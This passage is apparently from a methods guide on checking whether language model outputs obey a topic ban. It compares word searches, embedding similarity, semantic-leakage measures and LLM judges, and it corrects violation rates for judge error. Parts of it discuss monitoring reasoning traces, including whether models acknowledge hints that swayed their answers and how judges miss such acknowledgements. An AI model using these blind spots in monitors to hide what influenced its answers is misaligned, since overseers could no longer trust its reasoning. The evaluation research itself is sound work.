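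The line between explicit and implicit is odd. "I was told to" counts as explicit while "I've been told to" is implicit, and "The system prompt says" is explicit while "as specified in the system prompt" is not. An ordinary reader would see no difference within either pair, so the groups differ more in wording than in openness.

The patterns for direct references also match reminders to avoid such references. One model wrote in its reasoning, "Make sure not to use any 'based on my instructions' phrases." It quoted the phrase to avoid it, much as F uses the word "violins" to describe their absence. When the researchers labelled 120 reasoning texts by hand, 13 of the 36 that matched these patterns contained no reference to instructions under their definition. They wrote a filter that looks for words like "never use" in the 100 characters before a match, but didn't apply it to the main result.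 A similar filter could exclude F by looking for "left" before "violins", but it would also exclude "She had left her violin on the train."

Shi and colleagues report no rate with the implicit patterns included, so the effect of leaving them out is unknown. The 120 hand-labelled texts give a rough upper limit on that effect within the sample. The researchers found disclosure in 83 of them, counting references to the ban as well as to the instructions. The two explicit groups together caught 60 of the 83 and raised no false alarms. Catching the other 23 would have raised the disclosure rate from 50% to 69%, but the implicit patterns might have caught only some of them. Neither percentage applies to the models' reasoning in general, because the researchers chose the sample to include plenty of texts both with and without matches.

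## Measuring closeness of meaning with embeddings

A team can try to catch descriptions like C, which a word search misses, by comparing meanings with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The program that produces it, called an encoder, gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The team embeds the forbidden topic and the answer, measures how close the two embeddings are, and flags the answer if they are too close.

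Embeddings don't require a list of synonyms, since "fiddle" should have an embedding close to that of "violin". But an answer can be close to a topic without mentioning it, and the score also depends on choices unrelated to the answer.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings with only two numbers, it is

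$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}}$$

A simple encoder might output two numbers, the first for music and the second for daily life. Suppose it gives "violin" the embedding (1, 0), C the embedding (4, 3), and a sentence about a loaf of bread (0, 2). Cosines range from −1 to 1. The cosine with "violin" is $4/(5 \times 1)$, or 0.8, for C and 0 for the sentence about bread. Doubling C's numbers to (8, 6) leaves its cosine at 0.8, because only the direction matters.

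Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and usually no single number represents a clear concept like music. The formula is the same, but with more terms.

### One sentence in a long story

Suppose C is one of 20 sentences in a story about a baker, and the other 19 are all like the loaf sentence. The team can embed the whole story or each sentence separately. If the team scales every sentence embedding to length 1 and averages them, the story's embedding is (0.04, 0.98), which is almost the same as the embedding of a story with no violin in it.

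| How the team scores the story | Similarity to "violin" |
|---|---|
| Average of all 20 sentences | 0.04 |
| Average that favours typical sentences | 0.03 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 0.80 |

The middle row uses a weighting from *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) that gives more weight to sentences that resemble the rest of the text. That is reasonable for summarizing a text but bad for finding C, because C is unlike the other sentences. Many encoders read a whole text at once instead of averaging its sentences, but they still represent the story as one list of numbers, and a single sentence may have little effect on it.

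Taking the highest-scoring sentence solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If each sentence in a story that never mentions the topic has a 1% chance of scoring too high, a 20-sentence story has about an 18% chance of a false alarm, and a 100-sentence story about 63%. Scoring sentences separately can also miss clues spread over several of them. Scoring overlapping groups of two or three sentences is a sensible compromise.

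The choice between average and maximum also affects published results. For *WikiHint*, Mozafari, Gerhold and Jatowt (2024) collected hints for quiz questions and measured how similar each word of a hint was to the answer. Their hints scored 0.24 by the average, almost the same as the 0.23 for an older dataset. By the maximum, their hints scored 0.49 and the older ones 0.44, so the new hints looked somewhat more revealing.

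The team also has to choose how to phrase the topic. The single word "violin" may give higher scores to sentences that contain it. "A wooden instrument held under the chin and played with a bow" should be closer to C, but it also describes a viola. A team can embed several phrasings and keep the highest score, but this produces more false alarms.

### What a threshold of 0.8 means

The same cosine can indicate very different degrees of similarity in different encoders, which matters to a team that flags every answer above some cosine. Tacheny compared six common encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs about equally well (their correlations with the human ratings were 0.81 to 0.86). But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs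 at 0.8 or more, while a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted from 17.5% to 84.5% of the pairs, depending on the encoder.

Encoders place their embeddings in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts score well above zero, by an amount that depends on the encoder. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) reports that two encoders ranked 18,785 pairs of idioms similarly, but that very different numbers of pairs scored above the same threshold. A team that copies a threshold from another project may therefore flag nearly every story or almost none.

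Tacheny corrects each encoder's cosines by fitting a rising curve that converts them into human ratings. Before this correction, people also gave a rating of at least 0.8 to between 29% and 73% of the pairs that scored above 0.8, depending on the encoder. Afterwards, the figure was between 79% and 86%. Any two encoders still disagree about which of two pairs is closer in meaning in 8% to 15% of comparisons.

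The corrected scale fits only the kind of rating it was based on. When Tacheny applied the curves to two datasets in which people had rated how related sentences were, the corrected scores were generally too low, possibly because sentences can be related without saying the same thing. A team checking for a forbidden topic should therefore use its own reference labels to set its threshold.

Even a perfect correction can't change the order of the scores. If D scores higher than C, every threshold that catches C also flags D.

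### Related subjects, passing mentions and denials

D could well score higher than C, because it has an orchestra, rosin and a conductor, which all tend to appear in texts about violins, while C has a chin and a polished wooden thing. An encoder that places D close to "violin" is correct, since D is related to violins, but a text can be related to violins without mentioning them.

The opposite error occurs with passing mentions. "The removal men took the sofa, two lamps, the good saucepans and her violin" mentions a violin, but the sentence is about moving house and may score lower than D. A word search would catch the mention, so a team that uses embeddings should keep the word search too.

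Embeddings can also place a sentence closer to its denial than to a paraphrase. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed it closer to the negation, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. A larger test used pairs of sentences that people had rated as roughly similar, with scores from 0.6 to 0.8. On average, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in the pair in 52% of cases.

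*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. With a popular encoder, "Global warming is real" scored 0.81 against "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 against "There is no doubt that global warming is real." After further training on negated and hedged sentences, the first score fell to 0.39 and the second rose to 0.85. The training also lowered the encoder's average on 56 general datasets from 58.8 to 57.1 and its score for finding relevant documents from 43.1 to 35.8.

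The encoders do respond to negation to some extent. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" shifts an embedding in a fairly consistent direction in a model that matches text with pictures. However, cosine similarity still doesn't exclude what was negated. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found much the same in models that match text with sounds, where a negated description was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase of itself. A team therefore can't find violin-free stories by embedding "no violins" and looking for a high score.

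For many bans, this weakness does no harm. "No violin hung on the wall" mentions violins under the semantic rule, so the team wants it to score high. The weakness does matter for F, whose polite note will probably score higher than anything in the baker's story, so the team should remove such notes before embedding the answer. Negation matters much more if the ban is on a claim. If an operator forbids a model to say that a toy is safe for babies, an answer warning parents that the toy isn't safe would look like a violation.

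### Comparing answers with and without the topic

A raw score means little by itself, so a team can compare it with the scores of control answers, written for the same request without the topic in the prompt. If stories written under the violin ban are no closer to "violin" than the control stories, the ban had no effect that the encoder can detect.

This method comes from Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024). *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* studies semantic leakage, not bans. Semantic leakage occurs when a word in the prompt influences a part of the text it should have no bearing on. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o continued "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver".

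The researchers wrote 109 prompts by hand, each containing a concept such as a colour, an animal or an idiom. They paired each with a control prompt that left the concept out. "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" has the control "His favorite food is". For each pair $i$, they compared how similar the two continuations were to the concept $c_i$:

$$\ell_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(c_i,\text{test}_i)>\mathrm{sim}(c_i,\text{control}_i)\\ 0.5 & \text{if the two are equal}\\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(c_i,\text{test}_i)<\mathrm{sim}(c_i,\text{control}_i)\end{cases}$$

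The Leak-Rate is the average of $\ell_i$ over all pairs, as a percentage. If the test continuation is closer in 60 pairs out of 100, the control is closer in 30, and 10 are ties, the Leak-Rate is 65%. If the concept has no influence, the Leak-Rate should be 50%, because each continuation is equally likely to be closer.

Gonen and colleagues tested three GPT models and ten of Meta's Llama models at four temperatures, which control how random the output is. They drew ten continuations per prompt where possible and cut each after its first full stop. They measured similarity with SentenceBERT, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and BERTScore. The first two each give a text one embedding, and the researchers compared these embeddings by cosine. BERTScore matches the two texts piece by piece. All 13 models had Leak-Rates above 50% by all three measures, ranging from 61.2% to 85.5%.

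To check the automatic scores, two native English speakers who didn't know the purpose of the study read the continuations for two models. For each of the 109 pairs, they chose the text more related to the concept, or neither. Their agreement with each other was 0.68 on Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of judgments rank things (1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between people and BERTScore was only 0.39. For the larger Llama 3 model tuned to follow instructions, the Leak-Rate was 66.7% by human judgment and 71.2% to 77.3% by the automatic measures. Human judgments and automatic scores thus both show that leakage exists, but they often differ on which continuations show it.

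### How much the encoder decides

The choice of similarity measure changes the Leak-Rate a great deal, as these results from Gonen and colleagues show:

| Model and prompts | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 70.8% | 61.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, English | 76.3% | 71.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 67.6% | 48.9% | 80.8% |

GPT-4 leaked the least of all 13 models when measured with SentenceBERT, but the third most when measured with OpenAI's embeddings. In Chinese, SentenceBERT detected no leakage by GPT-4o, although human annotators found plenty. The researchers believe that SentenceBERT was trained mainly on English text. A team that gets a rate near 50% should therefore check that its encoder works well in the language being tested before concluding that the model didn't leak.

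Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, found an even sharper reversal among four small Qwen2.5 models. On the original 109 prompts, the 3-billion-parameter model was the leakiest of the four by BERTScore (83.0%) but the least leaky by SentenceBERT (73.9%). Smilga also compared these rates with those in the earlier study and suggested that Qwen models may leak more than the others. The SentenceBERT rates can't be safely compared, however, because the two studies used different versions of the encoder.

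Smilga also noticed that the measure counts justified repetition as leakage. After "The house was painted green. She saw a", one model continued "green house", which may refer to the same house. Gonen and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked for recipes that used a coloured pan. The blue pan led GPT-4o to suggest blueberry pancakes, but a recipe could also mention the blue pan, so they deleted such phrases before measuring.

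The most recent study, *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026), shows that a concept can leak when it describes someone other than the person the prompt asks about, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The study tested nine models on 246 concept prompts, each in three versions, for 738 in all. When the concept belonged to someone else, every model's Leak-Rate stayed above 50%, and four of the nine leaked more than when it belonged to the person asked about. These figures average BERTScore and SentenceBERT, which would hide a disagreement like the one Smilga found.

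In the second half of the study, the researchers tested whether the same thing happens with gender stereotypes. The models read that someone had walked past a cosmetics store, for example, and then had to give the person's likely gender. Concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% with a neutral control sentence to 34.8%. The researchers again compared answers with controls, but instead of using the Leak-Rate they counted words such as "she" and "he", a sensible change for such short answers.

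Chen and colleagues also had to deal with remarks like the note in F. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replied conversationally to about a third of the completion prompts, once remarking that the prompt was a trick question about horses. Such remarks repeat the concept and would have inflated the similarity, so the researchers gave Gemini a stricter instruction to write only the missing words.

These results make it plausible that the word "violins" in a ban could pull a story towards music, since its presence in the prompt alone may be enough. But the prompts in these studies contain no bans, so the white bear experiment is more direct evidence.

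### From a shift to a verdict

A Leak-Rate describes a set of answers, so a team can't use it to decide whether one particular story mentioned violins. It also can't be converted into a compliance rate, because the formula counts only whether the story or its control is closer to the forbidden topic. A difference of 0.001 counts the same as one of 0.4. Suppose that in one set of 100 stories, ten name a violin and the ban has no influence on the other 90. The Leak-Rate is about 55%, and the compliance rate is 90%. In a second set of 100, no story refers to a violin, but each is slightly more musical than its control. The Leak-Rate is then 100%, and the compliance rate under a semantic rule is also 100%.

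The Leak-Rate also depends on the control. If the user asks for a story set in an orchestra, a model with no ban will put violins in many of its stories. Stories written under the ban will usually be further from "violin" than these controls, so the Leak-Rate will fall below 50% even if a fifth of the stories written under the ban break it. A Leak-Rate below 50% then shows that the ban reduced talk of violins, but not that the model obeyed it.

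Long texts are also difficult to measure. The main tests used short completions, and cutting a story at its first full stop would usually remove C. Gonen and colleagues also tested whole stories about children with names such as Coral, who collected seashells. After deleting the names, they found Leak-Rates of 60.9% to 78.7%, but they relied more on reading the stories because leakage can take so many forms in a long text. Chen and colleagues still list long texts as future work.

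For single answers, the scores are most useful for deciding what to read first. A team can sort its stories by their highest-scoring sentence and have people start at the top, where violations should be more common. The team should also read a random sample from the bottom, since a story with a passing mention may rank low.

### Hints that should not give away the answer

Quiz hints pose a related problem, because a good hint leads to the answer without stating it. Researchers call it "answer leakage" when a hint reveals the answer. *TriviaHG* (2024) deleted any hint that shared a word with the answer, counting different forms of a word as the same. *HintEval* (Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that adds a check based on embeddings, which can detect similar meanings in different words.

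Their own example shows the limits of such a score. Michael Jackson is the answer to a question about which musician's album *Bad* produced five consecutive number-one singles. The hint that he is called the "King of Pop" gets a leakage score of 0.37, while the hint that he has 39 Guinness World Records, which would help far fewer people, gets 0.53. The toolkit's separate convergence measure, which estimates how far a hint narrows the possible answers, reverses the ranking, with 1 for the "King of Pop" hint and 0.64 for the records hint. If a ban protects a secret, convergence is much closer to what the team wants to know.

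The leakage score has some value, since its correlation with human ratings of leakage was 0.53. The researchers used it to filter 2,500 hints, removing the 286 that scored above 0.8. People then rated the leakage of the rest at only 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet the hints still helped another group of participants find the answers. Without hints, they answered 89 of 500 questions, and with them they answered 312 of the remaining 411, or 76%. (The paper gives 401 and 78%, apparently because it used the total number of correct answers by mistake.) The participants had the question and up to five hints, so a single hint may reveal much less. Still, a text can pass a leakage filter and let most readers name the answer, which is a problem when the answer must stay secret, though not in a quiz.

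*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of hints for models that answer questions about pictures, avoids the threshold by using a control. The researchers trained small text classifiers to pick the right answer from four options, with or without the hint. The hints never significantly improved the classifiers' choices, and a manual check of 100 hints found none that gave the answer away. However, the classifier test misses clues that the classifier doesn't know enough to recognize, so a classifier that has never learned what violinists do with rosin would find nothing in D.

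## Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge might be able to apply a written rule, whereas embeddings can only rank stories by how close they are to violins. The team gives the judge the rule and the answer, and it returns a verdict along with the words that support it. It could in principle catch C, pass D and excuse the note in F, all for the reasons in the rule. But it may use a different definition of mentioning from the rule's, and the team won't notice until a near-violation comes up.

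### Two prompts for the same job

The shortest possible prompt is "Does this mention violins?", which leaves the judge to decide what "mention" means. A fuller prompt contains the topic, the written rule and the whole answer, and might end like this:

> Apply the rule as written, even if you would normally use the word "mention" differently. First copy the exact words your decision is based on, or write "none". Then give the number of the line that applies and choose one label.

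The prompt should define the labels too:

| Label | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| No mention | Nothing in the answer names, describes or points towards a violin |
| Word | The answer contains a name for the instrument, its players or its playing |
| Description | The details fit the violin and at most one other instrument |
| Hint | Something in the answer is associated with violins but doesn't amount to a description |
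| Cannot tell | The text breaks off or contains a passage the judge can't read |

"Hint" here includes clues that nobody intended.

The labels record what the answer contains, and a short program turns them into verdicts. Under the violin rule, "word" and "description" are violations unless the judge cites line 7 (other senses and stock phrases) or line 8 (polite notes). "Hint" and "no mention" comply with the ban, and a person reads any answer labeled "cannot tell". If the user later explains that hints are forbidden too, the team can change the program without running the judge again.

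The next table shows how the two prompts might treat the six answers. It is a reasoned illustration, not the output of a model.

| Answer | One-line prompt | Label under the rule | Words quoted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Word | "violin" | Breaks (line 2) |
| B, first draft | Probably yes | Word | "fiddle" | Breaks (line 2) |
| B, second draft | Could go either way | Word | "violinist" | Breaks (line 3) |
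| C | Could go either way | Description | "under her chin, drew the bow" | Breaks (line 4) |
| D | Probably no | Hint | "rosin on her fingers" | Keeps (line 6) |
| E | No | No mention | None | Keeps (line 9) |
| F | Probably yes | Word | "violins" | Keeps (line 8) |

If the one-line prompt produces a "no" for C, the team can't tell whether the judge missed the description or detected it but didn't count describing a violin as mentioning one. The fuller prompt separates these cases, because a judge that labels C "hint" and quotes the chin and the bow has clearly detected the description.

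Quotations also make flags easy to check. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the answer, and a person can review a flag in a few seconds. But an accurate quotation can still be poor evidence. For example, a judge that labels D a description will quote the rosin accurately. Quotations don't help with misses, since a judge that overlooks a description has nothing to quote.

### A verdict or a scale

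Some researchers ask the judge for a score instead of a label. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewrote ordinary requests to draw out a concept, such as terms related to online gambling. They then tried to make Google's Gemma models keep the concept out of their responses, either with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the request) or by changing the models' internal activity.

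An LLM judge scored how well each response incorporated the concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers subtracted this score, $s_c$, from 2, so a response with no trace of the concept got 2. The judge also gave scores from 0 to 2 for following the user's request, $s_i$, and for fluency, $s_f$. The final suppression score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{2-s_c}+\dfrac{1}{s_i}+\dfrac{1}{s_f}}$$

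A low score on any part pulls the harmonic mean down, and a zero on any part makes it zero. But the mean doesn't show which part was low. A fluent, helpful response with a concept score of 1 gets $3/(1+\frac12+\frac12)$, or 1.5. A helpful response that avoids the concept completely but scores 1 for fluency also gets 1.5. For the system prompts, the average suppression scores ranged from 1.258 to 1.447, depending on the model and the set of concepts, and a reader can't work out a compliance rate from them.

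The ban and the score also used slightly different standards. In their template for writing system prompts, the researchers asked for a ban on all content "related to" the concept, while the judge scored how well a response incorporated it. If the concept were violins, D would count as related content, but a judge could reasonably say it doesn't incorporate violins at all.

For 20 formal concepts, such as writing only in capital letters, Wu and colleagues computed the concept score with small programs instead of a judge. Their emoji checker gives 1 for one or two emojis and 2 for three or more, so a response with a single emoji counts as half suppressed even though it would break a ban on emojis. A scale is useful for measuring how much of a habit remains. But a team deciding whether an answer broke a ban must choose a cutoff, and a score of 1 could mean either a faint hint or one brief,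 explicit mention.

### Several judges, or a word search first

A team can run several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges each get 20% of answers wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3$, or about 10%. But errors are unlikely to be independent when the judges are copies of one model or were trained on similar text. If all three treat rosin as a reference to violins, they will all flag D, and their agreement will make the wrong verdict look certain.

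Voting is more useful against errors caused by how the prompt is presented. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on classifying what one political actor did to another in a news report. The models were given a codebook, a set of written definitions for labelling texts. Reversing the order of its entries changed 21.2% of the labels, even though the definitions were the same. Overall accuracy only moved from 0.619 to 0.625, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. For the violin rule, a team could run the judge with the lines in several orders, keeping each line's number the same, and have a person read every answer on which the verdict changes.

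A team can also run a word search before the judge. Which answers the judge then reads matters more than the order of the two steps. Suppose 100 answers break the ban, the search catches 40 of them, and the judge catches 80% of the violations it reads. If the judge reads only the answers that the search flagged, it can clear false alarms such as F, but it will confirm only 32 violations and never read C. If it reads only the answers that the search passed, the two methods together catch $40 + 0.8 \times 60 = 88$ violations, but F stays wrongly flagged. If the budget allows, the judge should read everything. The team can then use the search results to check the judge, because something is wrong if the judge finds no mention in A.

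### Whether the judge sees the ban

For a single story, the judge needs only the topic and the rule, not the original ban. If "Don't mention violins" appears beside the rule, the judge may apply its own interpretation of the ban. The ban also shows that the writer was avoiding something, which can make E's silent wedding look suspicious.

In a longer conversation, the judge does need the user's messages, because line 10 of the rule depends on whether the user later asked about violins. The prompt can then state that the rule takes priority over the wording of the ban. It should also tell the judge to ignore any claims in the answer about the answer itself, since a story can begin with a note like F's and then include a fiddle.

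In both cases, the judge knows the topic, so its "hint" label is only an opinion about what a reader might notice.

### Typical errors

Like a human labeller, a judge that is looking for violins may find them in text that only mentions related things. It might label D a description, for example, because D mentions rosin, an orchestra and a conductor. Running the judge on decoys, the stories written without any ban, can show how often this happens.

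Judges can also miss descriptions that use none of the usual words. "The varnish had worn away where her grandfather used to rest his jaw" fits a violin or a viola and little else, so it breaks line 4. But it doesn't use the words "bow", "strings" or "chin", and a judge could easily miss it in a long story.

The hardest error to detect is a judge applying a reasonable definition that differs from the team's. It might flag F because the word appears there, despite the exemption in line 8, or pass "He played the voters like a violin", even though line 5 counts comparisons. Such a judge still gives the right verdict on A and E, so a test on easy answers won't reveal the error.

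### Whether models follow a supplied definition

Researchers have tested this by giving models definitions that conflict with what the models would otherwise do. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attached each definition in three codebooks for political texts to the wrong label. If the definition of a rally appears under the name "march", for example, a model that follows the codebook should label a rally "march". The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged over ten such rearrangements.

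| Texts | Followed the supplied definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

Training can make a judge more accurate without making it follow the supplied rule more closely. Further training on correctly labelled examples made two small models more accurate under the original codebooks. But when the researchers rearranged the definitions again, the trained models kept the original labels even more often than before, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Only one of the six combinations of model and dataset reliably improved at following the supplied definitions, by 2 points.

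Examples in the prompt strongly influenced the models. When Mishra and colleagues changed the labels on the examples to match the rearranged definitions, the models followed the new definitions much more often. A team that changes its rule should therefore update its examples. If it deletes line 8 for a user in mourning but keeps an example that excuses a polite note, the judge may continue to excuse such notes.

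Larger models can also apply their own understanding of a label instead of the definition they are given. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on labelling whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It measured performance by a correlation that is 1 for perfect labelling and 0 for chance. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and still averaged 0.74 when the definitions were swapped. A model that applied the swapped definitions would have averaged about −0.2 against the original labels, so GPT-4 seems to have mostly ignored the swap. In a separate test with plainly false definitions, GPT-4 declined to answer.

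One fair objection is that these tests are unnatural. A sensible person might also refuse to call a rally a march, and a model that refuses may still follow a definition that is only narrower than usual. He and colleagues ran a similar swap and got very low scores, but their prompts still contained some of the original label names, which may have confused the models.

Another of their tests reflects better on the models. They replaced the label names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1" but kept the definitions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.52 with the detailed codebook, compared with 0.15 when they had labelled examples but no full definitions. So the models used the definitions when the names were uninformative. A team can run the same test by replacing "hint" and "description" with codes and checking whether the verdicts change.

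Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, ran a test closer to the problem of judging bans. They had models label the same texts under two competing definitions of a concept such as hate speech, both of which scholars could defend. They also measured how many labels changed when they paraphrased a definition. Across six concepts and three models, switching definitions always changed more labels on average than paraphrasing did. So the definitions had some effect, though a change in labels doesn't prove that the model applied either definition correctly.

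The same comparison would work for violins. Suppose that switching from the semantic rule to the lexical one changes 20% of the reference labels but only 4% of the judge's verdicts, and that paraphrasing the semantic rule changes 3% of the verdicts. Then the judge is hardly using the rule. The judge's stated confidence won't reveal this. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) warns that models can apply incorrect definitions confidently.

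Most of these experiments used small models, and GPT-4 is now old. Newer models may follow definitions better, but a team still has to test the judge it plans to use, because a wrong definition can produce plausible verdicts.

### Deciding who made the mistake

When the judge disagrees with a reference label, the judge, the label or the written rule may be at fault. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose a way to find out which. A reviewer reads five to ten examples of the same kind of disagreement and checks each against the rule. If the rule clearly supports the human label, the judge made an error. If it clearly supports the judge, the label is suspect. If the rule is ambiguous or incomplete, the team may be able to fix it by clarifying what they already meant. If settling the disagreement would take an entirely new criterion, the team needs to make a decision about the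 concept itself.

For example, a judge might flag "He kept his sandwiches in a violin case" when people had passed it. The violin rule doesn't settle this, because line 2 bans names for the instrument, line 7 allows the word in other senses, and "violin case" arguably fits neither. The team should add a line about compounds instead of replacing the judge. If the judge had flagged D, however, it would have been wrong under line 6.

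Tai and Li revise a rule only when the same problem appears in most of the examples reviewed, and then test the revision on texts they didn't use to find the problem. The test needs separate texts because a team can always add lines to a rule until the judge agrees with every answer the team has already seen.

They also point out that human labellers may rely on habits that aren't in the written rule. In one project on how politicians claim credit, the original team reached an agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent people who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. An LLM judge is in the second group's position, since it has the written rule but not the team's discussions of cases like rosin.

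### An accuracy of 80%

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, show how misleading a judge's accuracy can be. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they wanted to know whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

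The judge was gpt-oss-20b. Its prompt gave examples of both verdicts and asked it to copy up to three exact passages as evidence, then answer true or false. If the reasoning mentions the professor but the model claims to have reached the answer independently, the verdict should be "false". The judge therefore had to find a stated influence, which is harder than checking whether a text mentions a professor.

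The researchers labelled 100 cases by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 80. Its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. The reported rates imply these counts:

| | People: acknowledged | People: not acknowledged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acknowledged | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Judge: not acknowledged | 11 | 75 | 86 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

gpt-oss-20b agreed with people on 80 of 100 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.22. A judge that always answered "not acknowledged" would have agreed with them on 84. gpt-oss-20b and people both found an acknowledgement in only five cases, although their overall rates were similar, at 14% and 16%.

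The researchers also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. False alarms fell from nine to one, which raised agreement to 87% and precision to 80%. But GPT-4o missed 12 of the 16 acknowledgements, one more than the smaller model.

Misses were the greater danger for this study. The researchers wanted to show, with two further tests, that reasoning can reflect how the model reached its answer even if it doesn't acknowledge a hint. One test replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes, and the other makes the model unlearn individual steps. If the judge had missed many acknowledgements, some of the texts classed as not acknowledging the hint in these tests would in fact have acknowledged it.

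They therefore reran both tests on a stricter set, keeping only texts in which the hint didn't appear even as a word. The results fell slightly in a few settings, but the overall pattern stayed the same. A word search is sensible here because reasoning that credits a professor will nearly always contain a word like "professor", but it wouldn't work for violin stories like C.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

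A team that knows how often its judge errs can correct the violation rate without correcting each verdict. It needs the judge's sensitivity (also called recall) and its specificity, the share of compliant answers the judge passes. The team estimates both by comparing the judge's verdicts with the reference labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two ways an answer can end up flagged. Let $\pi$ be the true violation rate, $p$ the flagged rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. Some flags are real violations that the judge caught, and the rest are false alarms:

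$$p = Se \times \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. Suppose a judge flags 10% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.80. The estimate then depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated violation rate | Estimated compliance rate |
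|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 0.95 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 0.92 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.85 | Below zero, which is impossible | Above 100% |

At a specificity of 0.90, false alarms on compliant answers could account for every flag. At 0.95, about 47 of every 100 flags are false. False alarms easily distort small violation rates because compliant answers are so numerous that even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags.

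The team also has to estimate the specificity, and a small sample makes that estimate very uncertain. If the judge passes 95 of 100 compliant answers, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. With the other numbers fixed, the true violation rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula in a study of reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from the reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 61 out of 70 (0.871) and its specificity was 91 out of 94 (0.968). The researchers set the estimate to zero if GPT-5.4 called fewer than 3.2% of the pairs in a larger set similar. That cutoff is the false alarm rate on the labeled pairs, 3 out of 94, so one more false alarm would have raised it to 4.3%.

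Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem, a flagged rate that is too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that evaluated AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge flags 10% of cases and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is around 50%. The paper treats this calculation only as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity by kind of defect, while the flagged rate counts turns in a conversation. For the calculation to work on stories, a team would need to measure sensitivity and the flagged rate in the same unit, either stories or sentences. The paper also warns that a team can learn almost nothing about the true rate from a flagged rate near zero.

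The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same everywhere, and Zaman and Srivastava's results show that this can be badly wrong. In their 100 labelled cases, the judge wrongly found an acknowledgement in 11% of the texts that had none. But when the hint was in metadata instead of a professor's opinion, the judge found acknowledgements in only 10 of 2,282 texts by Gemma 3 4B on one set of questions. A false-alarm rate of 11% would have produced about 240, so the formula would give a negative number for these texts.

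*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The paper also considers a method that avoids this division. In the simplest version, the team takes the violation rate that people found in a labelled sample, adds the judge's flagged rate on the full set, and subtracts the judge's flagged rate on the sample. If people find violations in 8% of 200 answers, and the judge flags 11% of those 200 but 10% of the full set, the estimate is $8 + (10 - 11)$, or 7%. The team must draw the labelled answers at random from the same model's answers, or weight them to match such a sample.

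## Testing whether a reader can guess the topic

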